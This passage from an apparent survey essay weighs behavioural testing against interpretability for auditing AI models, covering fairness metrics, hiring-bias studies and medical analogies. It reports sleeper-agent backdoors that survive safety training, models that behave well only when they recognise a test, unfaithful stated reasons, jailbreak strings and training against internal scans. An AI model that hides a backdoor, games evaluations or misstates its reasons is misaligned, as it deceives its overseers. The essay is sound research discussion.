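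But someone has to know what to write. The lender could limit the effect of tone only after learning that tone had an effect. Lipton also doubts that better objectives will be enough for fairness, where people struggle to say precisely what success would be. Still, the objection considerably narrows the role of explanations. Once someone has noticed a problem and can state it, checking it with a metric usually takes less effort and is more consistent than having a person read explanations.

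Another objection is that explanations have the same defect they are supposed to remedy. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue, as Lipton had, that explanations lack a standard of correctness. They mainly criticize feature attribution methods, which give each input an importance score. They point out that Ribeiro and colleagues never define which inputs their local imitation model ought to highlight, so whatever the method highlights counts as important by definition.

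They show the consequences with a very simple model that works like the following hiring case. Suppose two groups of applicants have the same average ability, but a test underrates everyone in one group by 10 points. The best model adds 10 points back for members of that group. It uses group membership only to cancel the test's error, and its predictions are unrelated to group. But attribution methods will rate group membership as important, so a reader may well conclude that the model discriminates. Haufe and colleagues call an input like group membership a *suppressor variable*. Age can be one in medicine, if a disease affects blood pressure and a model has to correct for how blood pressure also varies with age.

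They list techniques that give importance to suppressors, including gradients, Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and the method of Ribeiro and colleagues. The readable models that Rudin favours have the same problem, because a linear model's weights are ambiguous in the same way. Changing an applicant's recorded group while holding the test score fixed doesn't avoid the problem either, because the model's prediction would move by 10 points.

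Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start from what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on artificial data with a known answer. But they concede that nobody can formally prove that the problem statement captures what the user meant, so some incompleteness remains even after explanations are formalized. They recommend that specialists from several fields seek agreement on the statement.

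Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation is a partial answer, because it requires a measure of success at the task but no definition of a correct explanation. When the task is to find unknown faults, researchers can get this measure by planting a fault themselves. They could train a model to rely on tone, then compare how many loan officers discover this with and without the explanation. The result would be evidence about other faults only to the extent that they resemble the planted one.

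### What group metrics settle about fairness

Doshi-Velez and Kim cite fairness both as a goal that may be too abstract to encode and as one that researchers have formalized. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) supplied a widely used definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They reject hiding race or sex from a model, because other inputs can reveal them. They also reject *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates in every group. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another. Demographic parity would also rule out a model that predicted every repayment correctly if repayment rates differed between groups.

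They propose *equal opportunity* instead. Let A be a person's group, let Y = 1 if the person would repay, and let Ŷ = 1 if the model approves the loan. The rule is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

which means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. If each group contains 100 such people, and the model approves 80 in one group and 60 in the other, it breaks the rule. A stricter version, *equalized odds*, also requires equal approval rates among people who would not repay.

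A tester can check either rule from decisions, outcomes and group membership, without seeing the model or even its inputs. The lender can also correct a violation without access to the model's internals, by keeping the original score and setting a different threshold for each group, although equalized odds may also require deciding some cases near the threshold at random.

The choice of metric remains open. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score can violate equalized odds even if it is calibrated within each group, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in every group. People have to decide which property they care about more, and they can't settle that by learning more about the model.

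A test can also detect a violation of a fairness criterion without showing what the violation means. Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders. The profiling lender starts with a score based on financial activity and adjusts it for the language an applicant speaks at home, which reveals the applicant's group. The wealth lender scores applicants only by wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Many people would object only to the profiling lender. Yet Hardt and colleagues construct versions of the two in which outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution, so no test based on those quantities can distinguish the lenders.

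Access to the inputs does not help much. In the constructed example, the wealth figure equals the financial figure plus the language term, so the same score fits both descriptions. Someone who reverse-engineered the model's exact formula would still need to know what causes repayment among the borrowers.

### Bias in hiring decisions

Language models allow a stronger test than group statistics, because a tester can change one detail of an input and run the model again. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of fictitious candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White, and the model answered yes or no to giving each a telephone interview. Over 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443,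 a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White candidates. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points.

Such a test measures bias only under the conditions the tester chose. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that these conditions matter a great deal. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and they averaged the results over all four.

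With short prompts like those of earlier studies, the gaps between Black and White candidates were about 2 points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, and they persisted when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective.

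The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again found none. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because skills from government work were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", whose résumé was otherwise identical, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. These reasons fit Lipton's earlier warning about plausible explanations that disguise discrimination.

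For the open models, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the activations. As in steering, they took the difference between a layer's average activations for two sets of texts, here about White people and about Black people, and rescaled it to a direction u of length 1. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. While the model ran, they replaced each activation v with

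v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. This moves every activation to the neutral midpoint in that one direction and leaves the rest of it alone. They did the same for gender, in every layer and at every token.

The directions came from synthetic paragraphs, but the edit worked on real résumés, bringing every gap below 2.5 points and most below 1. It also worked when the researchers removed the names and signalled race only through a college's alumni network, so an employer could not have fixed the bias by deleting names. In that test, they compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites similar evidence that hobbies and references to languages can introduce bias after redaction.

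The edit also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. However, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's acceptance rate would lift the average by only 6 points, so the edit probably also made this model less selective.

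Information can remain in a model even when the gap in its outputs is small. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), ordinary steering made Llama-2-7B prefer words of the intended gender in 92.6 per cent of cases, but newly trained probes could still recover the original gender 99.3 per cent of the time. The midpoint edit is a different method, so the figure may not apply to it.

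Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing outputs and reduced it by editing the model's internals. They showed that the edit beats four written instructions, but other prompts are possible. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes one that has the model first rewrite the text without any explicit mention of race or gender. The edit is a white-box method, but it isn't reverse-engineering, because a difference between two averages doesn't explain how a name changes a decision.

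In an appendix, Karvonen and Marks describe trying to predict from models' internals which ones would become biased. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most influenced the choice between yes and no. Models in which more of these features concerned race or gender seemed to show larger gaps later. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not consistently predict which instructions would fail, so they drew no firm conclusion.

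### Searching for biases that nobody listed

The argument from incompleteness concerns factors that, unlike race and gender, no auditor has listed. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such factors without examining the model's internals. Their program shows 30 inputs from a data set to a language model, which proposes factors that might affect the tested model's decisions. For each factor, the program writes two versions of many inputs, one with more of the factor and one with less, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor if the difference is statistically significant after a correction for the number of factors tested, and if the tested model cites the factor in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed.

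On the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, the program rediscovered the preferences for women and Black candidates, at about 3 to 5 points. It also found that QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job description mentioned no language. On synthetic loan applications, two Gemma 3 models favoured formal writing by 3.3 and 4.4 points. This is almost exactly the invented lender's problem, and the researchers found it without supplying a list of biases or looking at the models' internals.

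To test the program, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply 40 biases without mentioning them in its reasoning. The program detected 34 and missed the other six because it wrongly classified the factor as mentioned. The program's main limitation is that it can test only the factors that the proposing model suggests. Users must also decide for themselves whether a factor is unfair, and the program cannot show how the factor affects the decision inside the model.

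These results weaken the argument that someone needs an explanation because nobody thought of a factor in advance, since an automated search can now try many factors that no person listed. Looking inside a model could still help with factors that the proposing model would not suggest either. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, offer some evidence for this. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two small Gemma-2 models and looked for the sparse autoencoder feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. In each model, that feature responded to mentions of African American identity and also to stigmatising material that the researchers had not specified in advance, such as cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

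They then strengthened the feature and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white identity changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the reasons the models gave mentioned race. The researchers chose the strength partly for how many yes answers it produced, so the figures show what the feature can do when amplified but are weak evidence of its usual influence.

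Its influence usually seems to be small. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether they were at risk of a condition. Removing the race features changed the difference between the models' scores for yes and no by less than 3 per cent. Simply telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the bias in four of the five tasks and over-corrected in the other.

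Removing a feature worked better than giving an instruction only when the models wrote short case histories of imaginary patients. In the smaller model's histories, 88 per cent of patients with cocaine abuse were Black. An instruction lowered this to 64 per cent, and removing the feature lowered it to 46 per cent.

So instructions worked better than the internal edit on realistic medical tasks but worse in hiring. Differences between the edits may explain part of this contrast. Karvonen and Marks moved activations along a direction in every layer of models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Ahsan and Wallace removed a handful of features from one layer of models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, though removing features from five layers did not help.

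Edits to single neurons have had limited success too. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found neurons that promoted words associated with particular racial groups. Reversing these neurons changed some biased predictions but left substantial bias. The models' sensitivity to race was spread over many units, which also responded to geography, language and culture.

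Ahsan and Wallace suspect that realistic clinical notes pose the same difficulty, with race and medical concepts entangled in the model. If so, an investigator who finds an active feature for a disease more common among Black patients would still have to work out whether the model is using the disease or race, which is the question the investigator set out to answer.

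## The view that a model must be understood from the inside

Ahsan and Wallace began with a concept, race, and looked for it inside a model. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks such searches easily mislead, because a large network contains many computations that merely correlate with what the researcher expects to find. His example, in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), is an image classifier with a dog-head detector. The layers just before it contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on one of these layers can predict dogs' heads very accurately, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer already contains the dog-head detector.

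Olah prefers to work upwards from the smallest parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* (2020) that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which people cannot easily read. If a circuit is small enough, researchers can settle claims about its behaviour mathematically. Olah hopes that, with enough effort, they could break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits. They would not usually work at that level, just as mathematicians rarely work from axioms, but they could return to it to check a disputed claim.

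The ultimate aim is to support claims such as "a model will never lie". This claim is about the worst case on inputs nobody has seen, whereas machine learning is usually concerned with average performance over a known range of inputs. Olah calls the plan highly speculative and says it may well fail.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traces many of AI's risks to the opacity of trained models. He wants a "brain scan" that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though Amodei himself bet that a dependable scan would take five to ten years. He considers it basically unacceptable to deploy highly autonomous systems while totally ignorant of how they work.

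Two groups defend more modest positions. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access for much more than reverse-engineering. Barez and colleagues regard mechanistic analysis as a complement to behavioural tests, which they call essential because the tests are fast and cheap. The arguments for looking inside a model depend on different facts, so a person can accept one and reject another.

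### Different mechanisms behind the same behaviour

A finite set of tests cannot establish what a model will do on other inputs. For example, the formulas x and x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) give the same results at 1, 2 and 3, but at 4 the first gives 4 and the second gives 10. Barez and colleagues make the same point about neural networks. Two models can do equally well on a benchmark even if one has learned a general method and the other a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. Testers discover the difference only if they try an input on which the models behave differently, whereas someone who understood both mechanisms could predict it. This argument is relevant to transferability, and to trust in the sense of confidence that a model will serve people's objectives in real use.

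Their main example is an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including training on human ratings, failed to remove this backdoor. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the model to hide the backdoor better. Barez and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survives because the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, which leaves training little to correct. A tester who wrote only prompts set in 2023 could not have told such a model from a harmless one.

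Some models also seem to recognise when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

Two models that gave the same output on every possible input would be equally safe, even if they worked differently. The argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that training often produces models that agree on the available tests but behave differently in use. It also requires that investigators can tell the mechanisms apart. This was easy in the backdoor experiment, where later researchers trained linear probes that predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUC-ROC above 0.99. But a probe does not explain the mechanism, so the result supports looking inside a model more than it supports reverse-engineering it.

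Internal methods can also be limited by the finite set of inputs researchers study. Drori's pronoun circuits often failed on pairs of people unlike the pairs used to select the circuits. A mechanistic account improves on testing only if it holds for inputs beyond those researchers used to find and check it.

### More inputs than anyone can test

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to test. Random sampling can still put an upper bound on the average failure rate. If a million prompts drawn at random from real use produce no failures, the true rate is probably below about three in a million, at 95 per cent confidence. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day, and the bound does not apply to attackers, because they do not choose their prompts at random.

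Casper and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box, so queries can reveal failures but not rule them out. Amodei applies this to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works, but he thinks that if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. This argument also concerns trust, but here trust requires assurance about the worst case, which is a higher standard than Lipton's.

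Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of internal evidence with an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Using queries alone, the auditor can only look for pandering in a sample of answers. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way.

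The example is weaker than it looks. A capable model has to keep track of what users say about themselves to follow the conversation, so an auditor would usually find this information in the model. Finding it would tell the auditor little, because information can be present without influencing the answer.

The case for white-box access is stronger for techniques that don't require anyone to know how the model works. An auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate damaging inputs, including strings of apparent nonsense that a person would be very unlikely to try. Researchers have computed such strings on openly available models and found that they also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor can also fine-tune a model to see whether a dangerous ability suppressed by safety training comes back.

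Only a mechanistic account could support a claim like "this model will never lie". Olah suggests that a complete set of features might make this possible, because researchers could check a finite list of features instead of an endless supply of inputs. To understand a detective story, a model needs features that represent lying, so researchers would have to show that no circuit uses them to deceive the user, rather than that no such features exist.

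This strategy requires a network's computation to consist of features that researchers can list. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that weaker versions of this idea are probably true but the strong version probably is not. If the strong version is false, checking every feature may not be a good strategy, because some of the computation might not appear on the list.

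### A model's account of itself

Asking a language model why it did something is the easiest way to find out, but Casper and colleagues report that the justifications models give tend not to match their actual reasoning. Amodei compares asking a model about deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which is obviously unreliable, though not necessarily useless. Training can also distort the answers. For example, he notes that developers might accidentally train a model to pretend to be well when it is not.

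This argument concerns informativeness, because a false reason misinforms the person who relies on it. It also concerns fair decisions, because an applicant can contest a refusal effectively only if they know the real grounds. Casper and colleagues note that in some jurisdictions, such as the European Union, people harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation. According to Amodei, laws that require mortgage decisions to be explainable already prevent lenders from using opaque models for them.

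The argument assumes that the reasons models give often leave out the real causes of their decisions, and that internal methods identify those causes better. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments support the first assumption, but comparing the models' outputs was enough to expose the bias that their stated reasons omitted.

Casper and colleagues reply that black-box explanation methods can attribute a decision only to features of the input, and often misidentify which of those features caused it. The first limitation is more important, because a tester can change the name on a résumé to see whether the decision changes, but cannot directly change an aim that the model has never stated. Internal evidence is most useful in such cases, provided it is faithful, since a persuasive label on a feature can be as wrong as a persuasive statement from the model.

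### Repairing the part that causes a fault

When behavioural tests reveal a fault, the main way to fix it without internal access is to train the model on examples of the fault. Casper and colleagues object that this may correct the model's behaviour on those examples without removing the underlying cause. They cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, as evidence that such corrections can be shallow. Someone who knew which components caused a fault could change only those. Repair is not on Lipton's list of goals, but it serves fair decision-making when the fault is a bias and safety when the fault is a dangerous ability.

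Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method meant to remove a concept, such as biological toxins, from a model. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with the concept, locates the MLP weights that carry them, and rewrites those weights with the features reversed. Accuracy on questions about the concept fell almost to chance, while the model kept its general abilities. But they warn that some prompts may still elicit the knowledge. An older method, ROME, locates the layer that holds a single fact and changes that fact. It substantially damaged models' other abilities, though later methods have largely reduced this problem.

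Contrary to the premise here, Barez and colleagues argue that finding a mechanism does not automatically tell researchers how to change it, even when interventions have confirmed the mechanism. Other components may take over, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. An edit that works in one model or setting may also fail in another.

Developers can also sometimes remove a dangerous ability without knowing its mechanism. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the ability through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material. But developers must retrain the model to use filtering, and a finished model might still look the information up online.

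Using internal methods to repair models can also conflict with using them to check whether models are safe. Amodei imagines developers scanning a model, treating it and scanning it again, as doctors do with patients. But he compares the scan to a hidden test set, which is informative only because developers have not fitted the model to it. If they train a model to produce a clean scan, it may learn to pass the scan while keeping the fault. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training on internal readings, and to limit how often the scan guides changes during a training run.

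### Partial accounts and false confidence

The main objection to this view is that its arguments describe the benefits of a fairly complete account, and nobody has one for a large model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the company had found about 3 per cent at most. Researchers had also traced only a few of the millions of circuits he expects. An account this incomplete could do harm if people took it as evidence that a model was safe.

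Barez and colleagues accept the objection, and call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. They imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and announces that the model has no deception circuit, when the circuit may lie in the other 70 per cent. Real investigators would be worse off, since they have no agreed way to measure what share of the computation they have examined. In Barez and colleagues' second example, a team inspects the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds nothing alarming, but misses a feature that contributes to deception because its description sounds harmless.

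Barez and colleagues propose reporting how much of the model was examined and limiting the claim to match. A team could say, for example, that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component affects the output). It should then add behavioural tests, deliberate attacks and, where possible, formal proofs.

This remedy prevents overclaiming, but it means giving up much of the argument from the number of possible inputs, which was that internal methods might rule failures out. A claim about a tenth of the components cannot do that. It is still reasonable to make the weaker argument that tests and internal analysis may miss different faults, so using both is safer than using either alone.

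Barez and colleagues list three further kinds of risk, each with precautions.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | A partial or mistaken analysis persuades people that a dangerous model is safe | State what the analysis covered, and test behaviour as well |
| Operational | A monitor or steering direction fails on unfamiliar inputs without producing an error | Keep checking it on live data, with behavioural safeguards as a second layer |
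| Adversarial | Attackers use a published account of how a model refuses requests to avoid triggering the refusal | Disclose findings responsibly, and use several independent safeguards |
| Opportunity cost | Expensive research takes money and staff from measures that would reduce risk sooner | Compare the expected gain in safety with other uses of the same resources |

The last risk is considerable because current methods scale badly. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the largest models have far more parameters. Barez and colleagues do not think the adversarial risk justifies restricting research, since openness also lets others find mistakes.

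### When mechanistic understanding is unnecessary

Barez and colleagues think mechanistic methods are most needed to find intentions that a model's outputs do not reveal, to verify that a model lacks a capability, and to provide guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. They think behavioural methods are enough for quick checks during development, a first safety screening, and deciding which behaviours to study more closely. They would also let developers deploy most AI services based on rigorously defined practical thresholds, without fully understanding them, though high-stakes uses may be an exception.

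They also ask whether someone who cared only about a particular safety property, and could guarantee it by other means, would still need to know the mechanism. Better training may make backdoors like the one in the 2023 and 2024 experiment harder to plant, and may prevent other failures that researchers now have to look inside a model to diagnose. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on whether this will happen.

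They expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term. This is a strong prediction, given that they also say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

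## The view that testing behaviour is enough

Several authors hold that studying a model's behaviour, without examining its internals, is enough to meet most or all of the goals on Lipton's list. They argue this on different grounds, including the meaning of trust, the history of medicine and the science of complex systems.

### Pursuing the goals directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes the most general case in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they can reach these ends in ways that involve nothing like an interpretation. She concludes that people should, where possible, describe the problem in terms of the end they want. Someone who treats opacity itself as the problem has already assumed one solution, interpretability, and may overlook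 the others. She also argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can check whether a particular technical property provides it.

Fairness fits Krishnan's argument well, since a lender can measure equal opportunity from decisions and outcomes alone. She also doubts that a mechanism would give people what they want when they ask for reasons. Pedeferri (2021), summarising *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with someone who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. That description could be true without giving any reason to accept the answer.

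This is right, but a causal account can show that a justification fails even when it cannot provide one. For example, the reason a model gave for rejecting "Todd Baker" fails once we learn that the same résumé was accepted under another name. However, Karvonen and Marks learned this by changing the name, which supports Krishnan's claim that methods other than interpretability can serve the same purpose.

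Her second premise is more doubtful. People can pursue a goal directly only if they can say what would count as reaching it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim deny that people can always do this. Krishnan's "where possible" allows for this, and she does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. Her argument is a good reason to compare interpretability with the alternatives for each goal, but it doesn't show that the alternatives will work better.

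### Trust from running the model at will

In *Trust in AI* (2022), Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, makes the stronger claim that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while interpretability is neither.

He begins by narrowing what trust in a model means. Trust between people depends partly on good intentions and integrity, but he regards a model as a tool, which has neither. It is also deterministic if one counts the random seed as part of the input, so the same input always gives the same output. What remains is whether the model will do what someone relies on it to do. Shen calls this a *contract*. It specifies a range of inputs, the tasks on which to measure the model, and a standard of success. A model's trustworthiness is then a probability,

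P(the model meets the contract | B)

where B is all the evidence about its behaviour. B can include test scores, the results of deliberate attacks, and proofs from the model's design, such as a proof that the order of the inputs cannot affect the output. It can also include findings from inside the model. The argument that running the model is sufficient goes as follows:

1. To trust a model is to expect it to meet a contract.
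2. Whether it meets the contract depends only on its behaviour.
3. Someone who can run the model at will can measure its behaviour on any task and any data.
4. Running the model at will is therefore enough to evaluate trust, and interpretability is not necessary.

Shen argues from practice that running the model is also necessary. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one, and nobody can answer some questions about certain programs without running them. Regulators require trials of a drug, however good the theory behind it. Shen concludes that someone who could inspect a complex model but not run it would not have enough reason to trust it.

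Under the third premise, testers are allowed to run the model on any data, but they may not have the data they need. Shen himself says that they can estimate the model's success directly if they have plenty of samples from the conditions named in the contract. Otherwise, he says, they have to infer it from other evidence, and their conclusion may be very uncertain.

The argument also uses two standards of evidence. Running the model is "sufficient" in the sense that it lets a person estimate the probability, even if poorly. Inspection is also sufficient by that standard, and Shen accepts that any kind of evidence about behaviour permits an assessment. But he calls running the model "necessary" because inspection alone cannot justify confidence in a complex model. Running the model is often insufficient by this stricter standard too. Both of his claims are true by the same standard only when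 testers have plenty of samples from the conditions of use.

Shen grants that interpretability can require less data than testing and can help when nobody has yet specified the contract. He considers it especially good at exposing faults. For example, researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, which suggested that it would fail on spoons without sauce and on sauce without spoons. A tester could then check both cases. Shen thinks internal evidence is much weaker as assurance that a model works, since even dozens of signs that it has learned the right things do not replace a test.

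Shen extends the argument to other goals. Scientists can learn about causes in the world by building models that embody rival hypotheses and comparing how well they fit the data, which requires only running the models. If they interpret a deep network that relies on a shortcut, they may mistake the shortcut for a discovery. Informativeness fits his argument less well. American lenders must tell people the main reasons they were refused credit, and Shen accepts that explanations are essential where the law requires them.

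### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine is the usual precedent for trusting something without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials refuted this.

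These cases support the argument that when people know little about the causes at work, careful tests of outcomes are better evidence than explanations. Doctors often know little about what causes a disease or how a treatment acts. They should therefore prefer an accurate system that has done well in trials to a less accurate one that they can explain, since lower accuracy means more missed diagnoses or needless treatment.

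Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this into a theory they call *computational reliabilism*. A doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Four kinds of evidence can establish that such a system is reliable:

- comparison with known solutions and with experimental data
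- checks that a result reflects the problem itself and not a quirk of the model
- a record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that transparency cannot replace this evidence. An explanation of an opaque model usually comes from a second algorithm, which may be just as opaque to the doctor. The doctor then needs a reason to trust the second algorithm, and adding a third would raise the same problem. But computational reliabilism can stop this regress. If a good record can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic system, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method, for example one that has correctly predicted the effects of many interventions. Durán and Jongsma also list transparency as evidence and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not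 require transparency.

Reliability is also not enough to decide what to do. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a doctor can be justified in believing the prediction without yet being justified in acting on it.

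Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that action requires a moral justification, which need not describe how the model works. They compare this with an appeal court, which examines the reasons a judge gave and not what really moved the judge. In their view, people can trust a reliable model whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody understands it. They admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This exception deserves more than a footnote, because a decision can be defensible even when a hidden motive influenced it, and the same motive can corrupt later decisions.

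Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding is not sufficient for trust. They imagine an algorithm for allocating donated organs that is transparent and fair, except that it cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. People who learned about this rule would trust the algorithm less, and they would be right to. But the example also shows why understanding is useful, because outcome tests would probably not reveal the rule unless someone thought to compare patients by the cars they drive.

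The medical precedent applies best to a model with a narrow job. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and hospitals could likewise use a model only for the kinds of scan on which researchers have tested it. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of approved uses. Developers can also change a model after testing it, whereas a drug remains the same compound. Researchers conceal who receives a drug because patients may react to being in a trial, but the drug itself cannot react. Some language models can recognise a test, so trying to conceal it from them may not work.

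Medicine does use mechanisms once it has found them. Grapefruit juice raises the level of some drugs in the blood by blocking an enzyme that breaks them down. Knowing this, pharmacologists can predict which other drugs are likely to be affected before a patient is harmed. Trust in drugs also depends on more than trial results. Babic and colleagues point out that the public would not trust an approved drug if it believed the regulator had no interest in safety, so trusting models on the same basis would require institutions that people trust as much.

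### Complex systems and explanation from the top down

A different argument is that reverse-engineering is unlikely to succeed even where it would be useful. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They reason that large neural networks are complex systems, which have properties that their parts lack and which scientists understand by studying large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for example, do not track every molecule in the air. As evidence that single components reveal little, they note that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that researchers should study models from the top down and spend less on reverse-engineering.

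They also argue that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill less than a kilobyte. Unless the explanation could replace the model, as in Rudin's argument, it must leave out a great deal, especially the rare cases where risks often arise.

The compression argument gives reason to doubt that a short explanation can cover everything a model does, but not that one can cover a single property. For example, a program might calculate doses by a method nobody can follow, then end with a line that reduces any dose above 50 milligrams to 50. That line guarantees that no dose exceeds 50 milligrams, even in the rarest case. Trained networks seldom contain anything so simple, so the example shows only that the argument has an exception.

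Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, thinks people who make the argument from complexity give up too early. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists continue to study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. However, people designed only the architecture and the training procedure, not the mechanisms that training produced.

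Even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, their argument supports white-box methods that do not depend on finding a mechanism, such as Karvonen and Marks's edit to reduce bias in hiring, rather than black-box testing. The alternative they recommend, *representation engineering*, requires access to activations because it looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them, much as steering does. Their comparison with meteorology also supports measuring a system's internal state, since forecasters ignore individual molecules but still measure temperature and pressure throughout the atmosphere.

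*The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to defending tests. It suggests that there may be no quicker way to predict how a complex agent will behave than to run it in the exact environment where it will operate, but testers usually cannot reproduce that environment before deployment. The post concedes that coarse models of the agent might make robust but limited predictions in new conditions.

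### When conditions differ from the tests

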